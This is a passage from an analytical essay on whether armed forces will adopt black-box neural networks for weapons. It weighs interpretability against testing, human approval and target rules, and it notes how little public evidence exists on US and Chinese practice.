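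However, commanders can get some of this reassurance from a black-box model through long testing, a human who approves each attack, or written rules that block certain targets. Hospitals and lenders have found similar substitutes for readable models. Armed forces also face less pressure to explain failures, because foreign victims can rarely sue and secrecy may keep the public from hearing about a mistake. Human approval may be little more than a formality if an operator has two seconds to judge each of a network's decisions.

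Fixed programs may still do well in jobs with clear physical limits, such as keeping a missile on course, where engineers can write down what the system should do. Recognising a camouflaged vehicle is closer to the camera problem in self-driving cars, and a military system would probably need a network for that. Armed forces could combine the two, as Aurora does in its trucks, but the rules would again depend on what the network recognised.

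Little public evidence shows which of these considerations prevails in practice. Announcements and contracts show that the US military wants frontier models quickly, but not how often commanders reject a system because they can't understand it. Error rates from real operations are mostly secret, as are any trials comparing a readable weapon system with a learned one. Even less is known about China, whose published principles and research papers can't show what its forces would accept in a war.
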